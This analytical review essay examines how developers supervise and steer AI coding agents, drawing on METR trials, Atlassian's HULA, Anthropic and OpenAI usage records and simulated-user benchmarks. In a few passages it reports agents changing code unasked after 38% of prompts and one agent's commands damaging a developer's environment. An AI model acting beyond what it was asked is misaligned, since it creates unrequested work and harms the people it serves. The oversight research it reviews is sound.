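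METR has since run a pilot that gave everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. The design can therefore show how much more one model helps its user than another, but not how much time either saves compared with working by hand.

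A much larger trial took place in India in August 2026. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a plan to randomise 6,806 employees of an IT services firm to no AI, a weaker version of GitHub Copilot or a stronger one. Everyone would attempt 14 programming tasks in one day, and hidden tests would score the code. Half of each person's tasks would come as formal specifications and half as interviews with a non-technical colleague. The same models would attempt every task alone, a comparison METR's trials did not include. However, the researchers removed tasks that the strongest model solved at its first attempt, a milder version of CentaurEval's filter. Employees who cannot code would all get AI, and the researchers would count their score without it as zero. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

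### What time per task leaves out

Some developers in METR's follow-up found it hard to report their time because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. When someone runs several agents at once, the time a task takes from start to finish can be very different from the time they spend on it.

Suppose a developer has three tasks that would each take 40 minutes by hand, and starts a separate agent on each at the same time. Each agent finishes after an hour and needs 15 minutes of the developer's attention. Each task takes 50% longer from start to finish than it would by hand, but the developer finishes all three in one hour instead of two. The tasks take 45 minutes of the developer's attention instead of 120, a saving of more than 60%. These figures leave out the effort of switching between agents and the mistakes the developer misses because their attention is divided.

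METR also measured only the developers' own time, including time spent responding to reviews but not the time reviewers spent reading. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision, so only part of the gain reached the firms' output. Because the firms chose when to adopt, this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. At a company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), pull requests per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026, and the demand for review had exceeded what reviewers could handle.

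METR's two trials never measured the agent alone, so they can't show what the developer's prompting and checking added. The closest evidence is a preliminary result in the 2025 paper. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet without a developer could often build the core of what an issue asked for in some of the same projects, but they left out documentation or tests or broke the project's style rules. At that time, developers still had to turn a partial solution into one the project would accept. Current agents may leave developers much less of this work, but METR's design would not detect the change.

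### Scoring quality and human cost together

Time alone also says nothing about how good the result is. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, combine quality and human cost in one score for each session between a person and an AI:

*P* = *z*(*Q*) − *z*(*C*)

*Q* is the quality of the result and *C* is the cost of the interaction. The function *z* converts each into the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task, which makes a rating out of five comparable with a token count. *C* is the number of tokens the person wrote plus half the number the AI wrote, since reading is faster than writing. Suppose two sessions both produce work one standard deviation better than average. If *C* is one standard deviation below average in the first session and two above average in the second, the first scores 2 and the second scores −1.

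Imai and colleagues found that token use varied widely among results of the same quality. Among top-rated travel plans, the highest token count was about 70 times the lowest. None of their four tasks was software engineering, but in the closest one, 42 students used GPT-5.1 to analyse a dataset in Python and produce a chart. Quality was negatively correlated with interaction length in that task (−0.48), but positively correlated with it when the task was to summarise related research (+0.55). Students whose chart sessions used more tokens were also more confident in results of the same quality, so they may have mistaken effort for progress, much as METR's developers felt that AI made them faster.

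The researchers report that the AI asked clarifying questions in 44% of its turns in productive sessions, against 27% in unproductive ones, and they recommend that it ask early. But both groups averaged about 1.8 such questions per session. The share was higher partly because productive sessions were shorter, and shorter sessions score better because cost is part of the score. An experiment that varied how early the AI asked would show whether the questions helped.

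For coding agents, minutes of human attention, including the reviewer's, would be a better measure of the team's cost than tokens. The formula would count every token an agent writes, and an agent may write thousands that nobody reads while the developer does something else. Hidden tests could supply much of the quality score. CentaurEval recorded both tests and time, but its participants worked on one task at a time. If a developer ran several agents at once, someone would have to record which task had the developer's attention at each moment, as METR did by labelling screen recordings by hand.

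## Developers guiding agents through real issues

METR's trials let developers use AI however they liked, so they can't show which ways of working with an agent are better. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, in *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, found that developers who split an issue into parts and checked each one before starting the next solved 83% of their issues, against 38% for those who handed over the whole issue and judged the result. But the developers chose their own method, so differences between the people or the issues may explain the gap.

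### HULA: a person at every stage

A year earlier, the software company Atlassian had built stepwise work into a tool for its own engineers. Atlassian makes Jira, a program in which teams record and assign their work as issues. Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, describe the tool, called HULA, which ran inside Jira on OpenAI's GPT-4. It had four stages:

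1. The engineer chooses an issue and the codebase it concerns.
2. A planning agent lists the files that seem relevant, and the engineer can correct the list. The agent then drafts a plan for changing each file. The engineer can edit the plan, or add instructions and ask for a new one.
3. Once the engineer approves the plan, a coding agent writes the changes. It revises them until they pass automatic checks for errors and style, or until it runs out of attempts. The engineer can then ask for another version.
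4. The engineer raises a pull request for colleagues to review, or moves the code to a separate branch to finish it by hand.

These are uniform checkpoints, since every issue stopped at the same places however simple it was.

Before releasing HULA, the researchers tested it without human input on two sets of completed work. On SWE-bench Verified, it picked exactly the right files for 84% of the problems and passed all the tests on 31%, about level with the sixth-ranked agent on the public leaderboard in September 2024. On 369 of Atlassian's own issues, it picked exactly the right files for only 15%. These issues had no usable tests, so GPT-4 rated how closely each change resembled the engineer's. It rated 30% of the changes highly similar, compared with 45% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4's ratings agreed fairly well with engineers' own on a sample of 203 issues (a correlation of 0.7), but similar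 code can still be wrong. Atlassian's follow-up, *Human In The Loop Software Development Agents Challenges and Future Directions* (2025), reports that such ratings vary and that running unit tests instead takes a lot of computing power.

The two sets differ in ways that affect how much a person can help. The median Atlassian issue was 75 tokens long, a quarter of the length of a SWE-bench Verified problem, while the engineers' own changes were almost six times longer than the benchmark's. Engineers at Atlassian often settle the details in meetings and chats. OpenAI had removed problems with incomplete descriptions from SWE-bench Verified, so the benchmark score was weak evidence of how HULA would do with a one-line request.

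### Where the work dropped out

Atlassian opened HULA to 260 staff in July 2024 and to 2,600 by mid-September. In two months, staff used it on 663 of more than 22,000 eligible issues.

| Stage reached | Issues | Share of previous stage | Share of all 663 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | | 100% |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% | 65% |
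| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% | 57% |
| Engineer raised a pull request | 95 | 25% | 14% |
| Team merged the pull request | 56 | 59% | 8% |

Of the 607 issues that dropped out, 281 did so after HULA had written code but before anyone raised a pull request. Some of those engineers may have finished the code on their own branches, which the count could miss. Even so, plan approval was a poor predictor of usable code. GPT-4 may have turned good plans into bad code, or engineers may have approved plans without much thought because seeing the code took only a click. A later survey offers some support for the second explanation, since only 41% of respondents agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the issue.

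Takerngsaksiri and colleagues present the 8% as evidence that such agents work in practice. It is hard to judge, because Atlassian did not compare it with results on similar issues that HULA or an engineer handled alone. It is also not comparable with most published merge rates, which count only attempts that reached a pull request. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those were merged without modification. HULA's equivalent merge rate is 59%, which leaves out the 86% of issues that developers abandoned before opening a pull request.

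### What the stages cost and what engineers valued

The survey went to 146 people who had taken at least one issue as far as code generation, and 109 replied. It therefore excluded people who gave up at the planning stage. Respondents rated the file selection highest, with 71% agreeing that the files were relevant to the issue. Most (61%) found the code easy to understand and modify, but only 33% agreed that it solved their task, and 67% disagreed that it was complete.

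Asked about benefits, 24 people mentioned less development time and effort, 18 mentioned getting simple tasks done, and 16 mentioned help with starting a plan or the code. The main complaints were that the code did not work correctly (25) or was incomplete (17). Two other complaints were about the tool's design. Fourteen people said that writing a detailed enough issue description took a lot of effort, and another 14 had trouble going back to change an earlier stage. Engineers who noticed in the code that the plan was wrong could not easily return to fix it, so the early checkpoint was least useful to them. Atlassian did not measure how long engineers spent reviewing, and the time savings are the engineers' own impressions.

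### What Atlassian did next

HULA is now mainly of historical interest. Atlassian's 2025 *Introducing HULA* reported about 900 merged pull requests, a small number for a company whose engineers had submitted more than 950,000 in 2024. Atlassian's later coding agent, Rovo Dev, works in the background from a Jira issue. The developer can review a plan before the agent edits the code, runs tests and prepares a pull request.

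Much of the delegated work is narrow. Atlassian describes using the agent to remove old feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a program on or off and are no longer needed once everyone has the feature. Of 31 pull requests, 29 needed no manual code changes. Each issue specified which flag to remove, its final state and where it appeared in the code, which is far more detail than HULA's issues typically included. The result reflects a better model, a clearer request and an easier job, but how much each contributed is unknown. One Atlassian engineer reports merging over a hundred pull requests in a couple of weeks by delegating tasks of low to medium complexity.

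In September 2026, Atlassian announced features for running agents continuously, according to SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian upgrades AI coding agents for always-on software development* (2026). The agents will search the backlog for well-defined issues that nobody has taken and open pull requests for them, while people set the standards and decide what to merge. Atlassian was at first offering this only to selected customers. HULA's checkpoints on the file list, the plan and the code would largely disappear for such work. In *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, Atlassian now warns that too many approvals leave agents idle and lead people to approve without reading, and it recommends keeping approvals for actions that are hard to undo. Atlassian sells the software, and its guidance cites no trial of the different arrangements.

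Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* compares codebases that adopted Rovo Dev with similar ones that did not (3,400 in total) and finds that adopters merged 19% more pull requests a month. Matching can't rule out that teams adopt a coding agent when they are about to do more work anyway, and AI can inflate pull-request counts. In a March 2026 survey of Atlassian's own developers, the median Rovo Dev user reported saving 4 to 6 hours a week. The developers METR studied misjudged their own savings, so this figure should be treated with caution too. Atlassian has not yet measured the quality of the resulting code as carefully.

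### Handing over the issue or working in steps

Kumar and colleagues, whose study first appeared as *Sharp Tools* (2025), watched 19 Microsoft employees work on 33 open issues in open-source projects they had already contributed to. Each session lasted about an hour. Participants used Cursor's agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers asked them to use it for everything except small edits. Only three had used Cursor before.

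Participants dropped four issues for outside reasons, such as doubting that the reported problem was real. They solved 16 of the other 29, or 55%. An issue counted as solved if the participant was satisfied enough with the change to submit it, in some cases after further setup or testing. Nobody ran hidden tests or waited to see whether the maintainers would merge the change, so the measure depends on the participants' judgement.

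Ten participants pasted in the whole issue description and asked the agent to solve it. Others divided the issue into smaller tasks and moved on to the next only when they were satisfied with the last. Working in steps took an average of 11.0 prompts per issue, compared with 7.0 for handing over the whole issue, and succeeded on 83% of issues, compared with 38%. The study reports only these percentages, but they would fit about 10 solved issues out of 12 for working in steps and 6 out of 16 for handing over the whole issue. If those counts are right, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance (p of about 0.02 on Fisher's exact test), but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because several issues came from the same people.

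Some of the study participants' prompts only gave the agent information it could have found for itself, such as the fact that the build was failing. Others drew on knowledge of the project. For example, one participant explained that the team does not usually set an upper bound, apparently on a version number, and that 3.10 should be fine. Participants solved 14 of the 22 issues on which they supplied such expert knowledge and 2 of the 7 on which they did not, but this difference could easily be due to chance. They included expert knowledge in about half of their requests for new code and about two-thirds of their requests to correct the agent's code. Seeing a mistake apparently reminded them of what the agent did not know. If so, developers asked to write everything down beforehand will leave out some of what they know.

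Developers did not always tell the agent what they knew. One participant saw that the tests were taking unusually long and knew from experience with the project that they were failing. Instead of telling the agent, the participant began working on the problem by hand while the agent found out for itself.

This involvement took participants' attention. They followed the agent's work live after 84% of their prompts and read the changed lines after 67% of the responses that changed code. The agent also created work by changing code after 38% of the prompts in which participants had not asked for a change, and one participant had to abandon an issue after the agent's commands damaged the development environment.

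### The method, the person or the issue

Kumar and colleagues conclude that developers should collaborate actively instead of merely passing error messages to the agent. That is sensible advice, but their data can't show that working in steps caused the higher success rate. The gap could appear even if the method made no difference, because a problem one understands is easier both to break up and to solve. Suppose that developers understand 12 issues well and solve 90% of them by either method, and understand another 12 poorly and solve 30% of them by either method. If they work in steps on 10 of the well-understood issues and 2 of the others, they will solve 80% of the issues they tackle in steps and 40% of those they hand over whole.

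The study contains hints of such differences. Participants who worked in steps read the existing code by hand on 83% of their issues, compared with 60% for the rest, so they may have been more thorough in general. Success also varied with the kind of issue, as participants solved all five bugs that affected only the user interface but 5 of the 13 other bugs. Prompt counts are a particularly poor guide to cause and effect. Participants averaged 10.3 prompts on the issues they solved and 7.1 on those they didn't, but people who give up early also send fewer prompts.

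The bias could also make the gap understate the benefit of working in steps. One participant trusted the agent with self-contained issues but guided it through those that touched many parts of the codebase. If others did the same, the issues they tackled in steps were harder.

Later studies confirm that developers' methods depend on who they are and what they are working on. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. Nine of the 13 were working within their expertise and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead and focused on its decisions and on whether the program behaved correctly. Any difference in success between expert reviewers and novice delegators would therefore partly reflect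 expertise. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found a similar split in 6,819 pull requests made with agents. Core developers mostly delegated documentation and tests, and they merged more successfully. Peripheral developers delegated a wider range of work and were more likely to merge it before they finished verifying it.

Closely observing 19 people is a good way to learn what developers do and where an agent fails. A log would not have recorded that someone recognised failing tests by how long they took. But it is a poor way to estimate how much a method raises the success rate. To estimate this, researchers would have to randomly assign the method for each issue, as METR did with access to AI, and have someone else judge the results. Usage records from AI companies cover far more people, but those people also choose their own methods.

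Developers' habits have changed since Microsoft's sessions in early 2025. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced agent users, most of them on Claude Code or Codex, work on tasks from their own projects. They divide supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching (correcting the agent through further instructions), fixing by hand, and updating reusable material such as standing instructions. Applying this scheme to Reddit discussions, they found developers concentrating their effort on the plan, handing some of the checking to other agents, and writing down guidance they would otherwise have to repeat. This approach combines the two methods, because the developer guides the plan closely and then delegates the coding. Park and colleagues did not measure whether it works better.

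### A copilot compared with an agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison, although it compares tools rather than methods. Twenty students spent 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 40 minutes with the open-source coding agent OpenHands, in random order. In this study, Copilot suggested code and answered questions, while the students ran the code themselves. OpenHands, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could edit files and run commands on its own. Each student did the same type of task with both tools, either analysing data, adding a feature or fixing a bug. All of them regularly used Copilot or a similar tool, and none had used a coding agent.

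The share of tasks solved correctly was 35% higher with the agent, give or take 15% (probably percentage points and a standard error, given how the researchers calculated them). Nobody solved either of the data-analysis problems without the agent. Much of the effort saved was on chores. With Copilot, students installed packages, ran the program and copied error messages into the chat, and one spent about eight minutes setting up the environment. OpenHands did most of this itself. In CentaurEval, small repairs of the same kind had raised the agent's own score.

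For correct solutions, students spent an average of 25.1 minutes of effort with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands, but the two figures were measured differently. Chen and colleagues counted the whole session as effort for Copilot, while for OpenHands they counted only the periods between the agent's last action and its response to the next message. Tasks took 27.9 minutes from start to finish with OpenHands, so its effort figure leaves out about 15 minutes when the agent was working. A developer who does something else during that time spends half as much effort with OpenHands as with Copilot. A developer who watches throughout, as Kumar and colleagues' participants usually did, spends almost 3 minutes more. The averages also cover different mixes of tasks, since those for OpenHands include problems that nobody solved with Copilot.

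Chen and colleagues did not run OpenHands without a student and, like CentaurEval, picked tasks that existing agents had failed. Their results therefore compare the two tools when students use them, but do not measure what the students contributed. Some of the researchers work for All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) later compared versions of OpenHands using ratings from a larger group of real users, and found that benchmark results do not always match users' experience.

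The students in Chen and colleagues' study had mixed feelings about the agent, OpenHands. Three-quarters reported less mental load with it, and 70% said it let them accomplish new tasks. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, against 25% for OpenHands (p = 0.07), and one remarked that OpenHands made it easy not to think. The researchers did not test the students' understanding, so these reports may not reflect how well they understood the code. Sixty percent said they would not continue with OpenHands in preference to Copilot, and 20% said they would.

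## What usage records from Anthropic and OpenAI show about steering

Companies that run coding agents have records of far more work than researchers could observe directly. Records from Anthropic and OpenAI show that people mostly decide what an agent should do and let it work out how. People who know the subject of the task get better results. OpenAI's researchers intervened in more than half of the long tasks that their agents completed. The records can't show how many of those tasks would have failed without intervention, because people chose when to step in.

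### How a model classified 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude, Anthropic's own model, read the transcripts and classified three things that bear on steering:

- Decisions. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in a session and sorted them into two kinds. Planning decisions settle the goal, the general approach and the point at which the work is finished, while execution decisions settle details such as the files to edit and the commands to use. It then credited each decision to the user or to the agent.
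- Expertise. Claude rated the user's apparent knowledge of the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked the agent to check, and which of the two tended to correct the other.
- Success. Claude judged whether the user had achieved what they set out to do. A verified success also needed at least one hard sign in the transcript, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work or the user's explicit confirmation.

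Expertise in this sense depends on the task rather than the person's job. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they specify exactly which rules a script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong.

Anthropic could check some of these labels against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. No such records exist for expertise, and sessions can be too long and complex for people to label reliably. Anthropic also compared Claude's labels with those of a strong reference model, which agreed on a majority of sessions. Majority agreement is a modest standard, and two models can make the same mistake.

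### People chose the goal and the agent chose the steps

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took about ten actions per prompt. When users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, the agent took about eight actions per turn. When the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16.

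These shares count all decisions equally, so choosing how a company will store its customers' data counts the same as choosing which page to build first. Some decisions are also hard to attribute, because if the agent proposes a plan and the user accepts it, either could reasonably get the credit. The 70% is therefore a rough description of who steers, and it does not measure how much the steering matters.

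Experts got more work out of each prompt. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and a typical expert prompt to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap reflects who the experts are and what they work on. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale added 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, whereas the unadjusted number more than doubles.

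### Expertise and success

The success rates below account for differences in the kind and value of the work, its subject, the month, and whether the user worked in software. A session counted as in trouble if its transcript contained strong evidence of a problem, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
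| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed with no code written, after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to help nearly as much as mastery. Programming background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software workers, though Anthropic notes that they may be more likely to tell the agent they got what they wanted, which counts as verification.

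The same problem affects the expertise ratings, because Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who asks the agent to run the tests looks more expert and also produces the evidence needed to count a success as verified. If novices and experts both succeeded in 60% of their sessions, but the transcripts contained hard evidence for a quarter of the novices' successes and half of the experts', verified success would be 15% for novices and 30% for experts. These rates are close to the published figures, even though expertise makes no difference to actual success in this example.

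That can't be the whole explanation, since novices also did worse on partial success, which requires no hard evidence. But a model that has read how a session ends may rate the earlier instructions higher or lower because of it. A session in which the agent keeps having to correct the user will also tend to score low on both expertise and success. Among troubled sessions, the comparison may also be skewed because experts complain about flaws that novices never notice, which would place healthier sessions in the experts' group. Rating each user's expertise from the opening message alone, or from sessions on similar work, would remove much of the overlap between the expertise and success ratings.

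Even with a clean measure, something other than steering could explain the link. Someone who understands a problem may choose tasks that are easier for an agent in ways that the adjustments for type and value of work miss. Anthropic also can't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards. It left out sessions that ran without a person, so it had no comparison with the agent working alone.

### Approving less and interrupting more

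An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions to about 9% for more experienced users.

Anthropic suggests that new users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may only reflect users finding the setting to change this. Now that auto mode is the default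 in terminal sessions, new users start out working more like experienced users, but without their practice.

The most experienced group is also unusual. Anthropic included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent and left early are not in this group. Following the same users over time would show whether individuals change with experience or cautious people leave.

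Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The study shows that heavy users abandon such approvals when they can. It doesn't show whether those users catch as many serious mistakes by interrupting the agent as they would by approving each action. Anthropic also sells the product that such rules would slow down.

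Anthropic also argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and the median turn about 45 seconds, whereas METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR measures how long a person would need and Anthropic measures elapsed time. Since the model fails the other half of those tasks, a developer may be right to check on one before it ends.

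### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the public logs in *SWE-chat*, by contrast, agents seldom asked anything. The two studies cover different users and may count questions differently.

Claude also grouped the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

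| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
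| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a third of the agent's stops are to get test results or access, which a better-equipped working environment could often supply. Nearly half are to have the user make a choice or clarify a vague request, which requires someone who knows what the user wants. It is unknown whether those questions came at useful moments. Anthropic says that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask when it should, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it stops.

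On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The true shares are probably lower, because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude had sometimes misclassified actions as involving a person. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so human attention does not automatically go to the work that needs it most.

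Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The intervention average covers all sessions, not just those tasks. Anthropic also released better models during those months. The staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help or because they had learned to leave it alone.

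### Interventions by OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives similar figures for the company's research organisation. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks that staff had delegated, grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concluded that agents still needed significant steering, especially as tasks became more complex.

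That figure counts a task with one short reply the same as a task with an hour of joint debugging. It also covers only successful tasks. If researchers intervened in 60% of all long tasks, regardless of outcome, 60% of the successes would include an intervention even if the interventions made no difference.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents' success rate without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks worth two to four hours of human effort, and from 13% to 35% for tasks worth four to eight hours. The hours are estimates, and OpenAI had updated its method since September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so better choices about which tasks to delegate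 could have contributed to the increase, as could better models.

The rate of unaided success would also rise if busy researchers stopped nudging agents that were going to succeed anyway, because a task that succeeds after a nudge does not count as unaided. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, which leaves little time to watch each one. The 54% of shorter tasks that were not unaided successes include both failures and tasks that a person helped to finish, so the figure does not show how many succeeded only because a researcher helped.

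The unaided success rate also varied greatly by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single company-wide rate of human involvement would be too high for some of this work and too low for the rest.

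### Why the records do not show that intervening works

People tend to intervene when a task is going badly, which makes intervention look less useful than it is. Suppose there are 100 long tasks, 50 routine and 50 difficult. The agent alone completes 80% of the routine tasks and 20% of the difficult ones, and intervening raises either rate by 20 percentage points. If people intervene in 10 routine tasks and 40 difficult ones, 26 of those 50 tasks will succeed (52%), compared with 34 of the 50 they leave alone (68%). Intervention would look harmful in the log, even though it helped on both kinds of task.

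The bias can also go in the opposite direction, if people quickly abandon hopeless sessions and keep guiding those that are nearly right. Without knowing how often each happens, a researcher can't tell whether the raw figures overstate or understate the value of steering.

Both companies could run better tests. Anthropic could randomly vary whether Claude Code asks the user or picks the likeliest answer and continues when it reaches an unclear point. OpenAI could rerun completed tasks from the same starting files with only the researcher's first message, then compare the results with the originals. The reruns would estimate how well the agent does alone, which most studies of people and agents don't measure. The comparison would be somewhat unfair to the agent, though, because people write shorter first messages when they expect to add details later.

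### Whether human effort moves to specification and evaluation

Wang and colleagues argue that better agents will change what people contribute without making them unnecessary. They want researchers to measure four things besides task success:

- task alignment: how closely the agent's understanding of a request matches what the user meant;
- steerability: how closely the agent's later steps match what the user wanted an intervention to achieve;
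- verifiability: how often the user's judgement of the result agrees with the truth;
- adaptability: how much the agent improves with experience of a user and a project.

Steerability, for example, is an average over a person's interventions:

*S* = average of sim(steps the agent took after the intervention, steps the user intended)

The function "sim" measures how similar the two sequences of steps are. Neither company's count of interventions measures that similarity. If a user corrects an agent a second time because it ignored the first correction, the count goes up even though steerability is low.

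The strongest of the three objections the paper answers is that AI will soon take over coding, which would make research on collaboration short-lived. Wang and colleagues reply that more ambitious tasks involve more decisions, so human effort will move to specification and evaluation. They cite the growth of separate tools for reviewing code and editing web pages as a sign that people still want to take part.

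Anthropic's 70% and 20% figures fit the specification half of this prediction. They are averages over seven months, so they show how work was divided but not whether the division was changing. Claude Code also made about 30% of the planning decisions, so specification is not reserved for people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. People still supplied the broad prompt and the supervision, but each prompt covered more of the work.

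OpenAI's evidence on planning is mixed. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced up to August, though deciding to drop a project takes far fewer words than writing the code for one. Staff OpenAI interviewed credited people with the sampled ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra model, but said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One interviewee had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas.

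The evaluation half of the prediction is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's results by type of work. Agents did best at watching training runs for problems and much worse at writing the code that serves models. If they were taking over implementation and leaving checking to people, they should have done best at writing code. The tasks may differ in difficulty for other reasons, and spotting a failing run is easier than judging whether a finished program does what its users need. People still seem necessary for that second kind of judgement. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. But some routine checking appears to be among the first jobs that agents take over.

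Unclear specification may also explain part of the gap between benchmarks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of internal tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. That is about a thirty-third of the task length projected from benchmark scores. Naam had already raised the success rate to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The size of that allowance is uncertain, which matters here because a clearer request could help an agent complete an ambiguous task but not an impossible one.

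The second objection is that human studies cost too much to run at scale. Wang and colleagues reply that researchers can use automatic measures of code readability and complexity, simulated users, and preferences collected from people's ordinary use of a tool. The companies' records support the last suggestion, because Anthropic studied 235,000 people without recruiting any of them. But the companies did not control the choices people made, so a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without making the comparison less biased.

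The third objection is that researchers should improve what models can do and leave interaction to product designers. Wang and colleagues answer that collaboration has to be part of training, as when training on human preferences turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. The fall in interventions at Anthropic fits the objection, since more capable models may simply need less help. But Anthropic also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and its records don't separate the effect of that training from the effect of better coding.

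## HiL-Bench and other tests with a simulated person

Usage records can't show how a task would have gone if the person had said nothing, so researchers run the same task with and without answers from a simulated user, a language model that holds information the coding agent lacks. Agents solve far more of these tasks when they have the missing information, but the models of 2025 and early 2026 often failed to ask for it. The best models of late 2026 do much better. These tests are a weaker guide to what a real developer adds, because a simulated user replies at once, takes up nobody's time and usually knows the right answer.

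### The same issue with and without its details

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started from the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, whose descriptions OpenAI's screeners had found complete. GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each issue, which contained on average about 18% of the original's words. The researchers then ran the OpenHands agent with six different models in three settings:

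- Full: the agent gets the complete issue and cannot ask questions.
- Hidden: the agent gets only the summary and cannot ask questions.
- Interaction: the agent gets the summary and can question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, which has the complete issue and a list of the files to change.

The simulated user answers only from this material. If the answer isn't there, it replies that it doesn't have the information.

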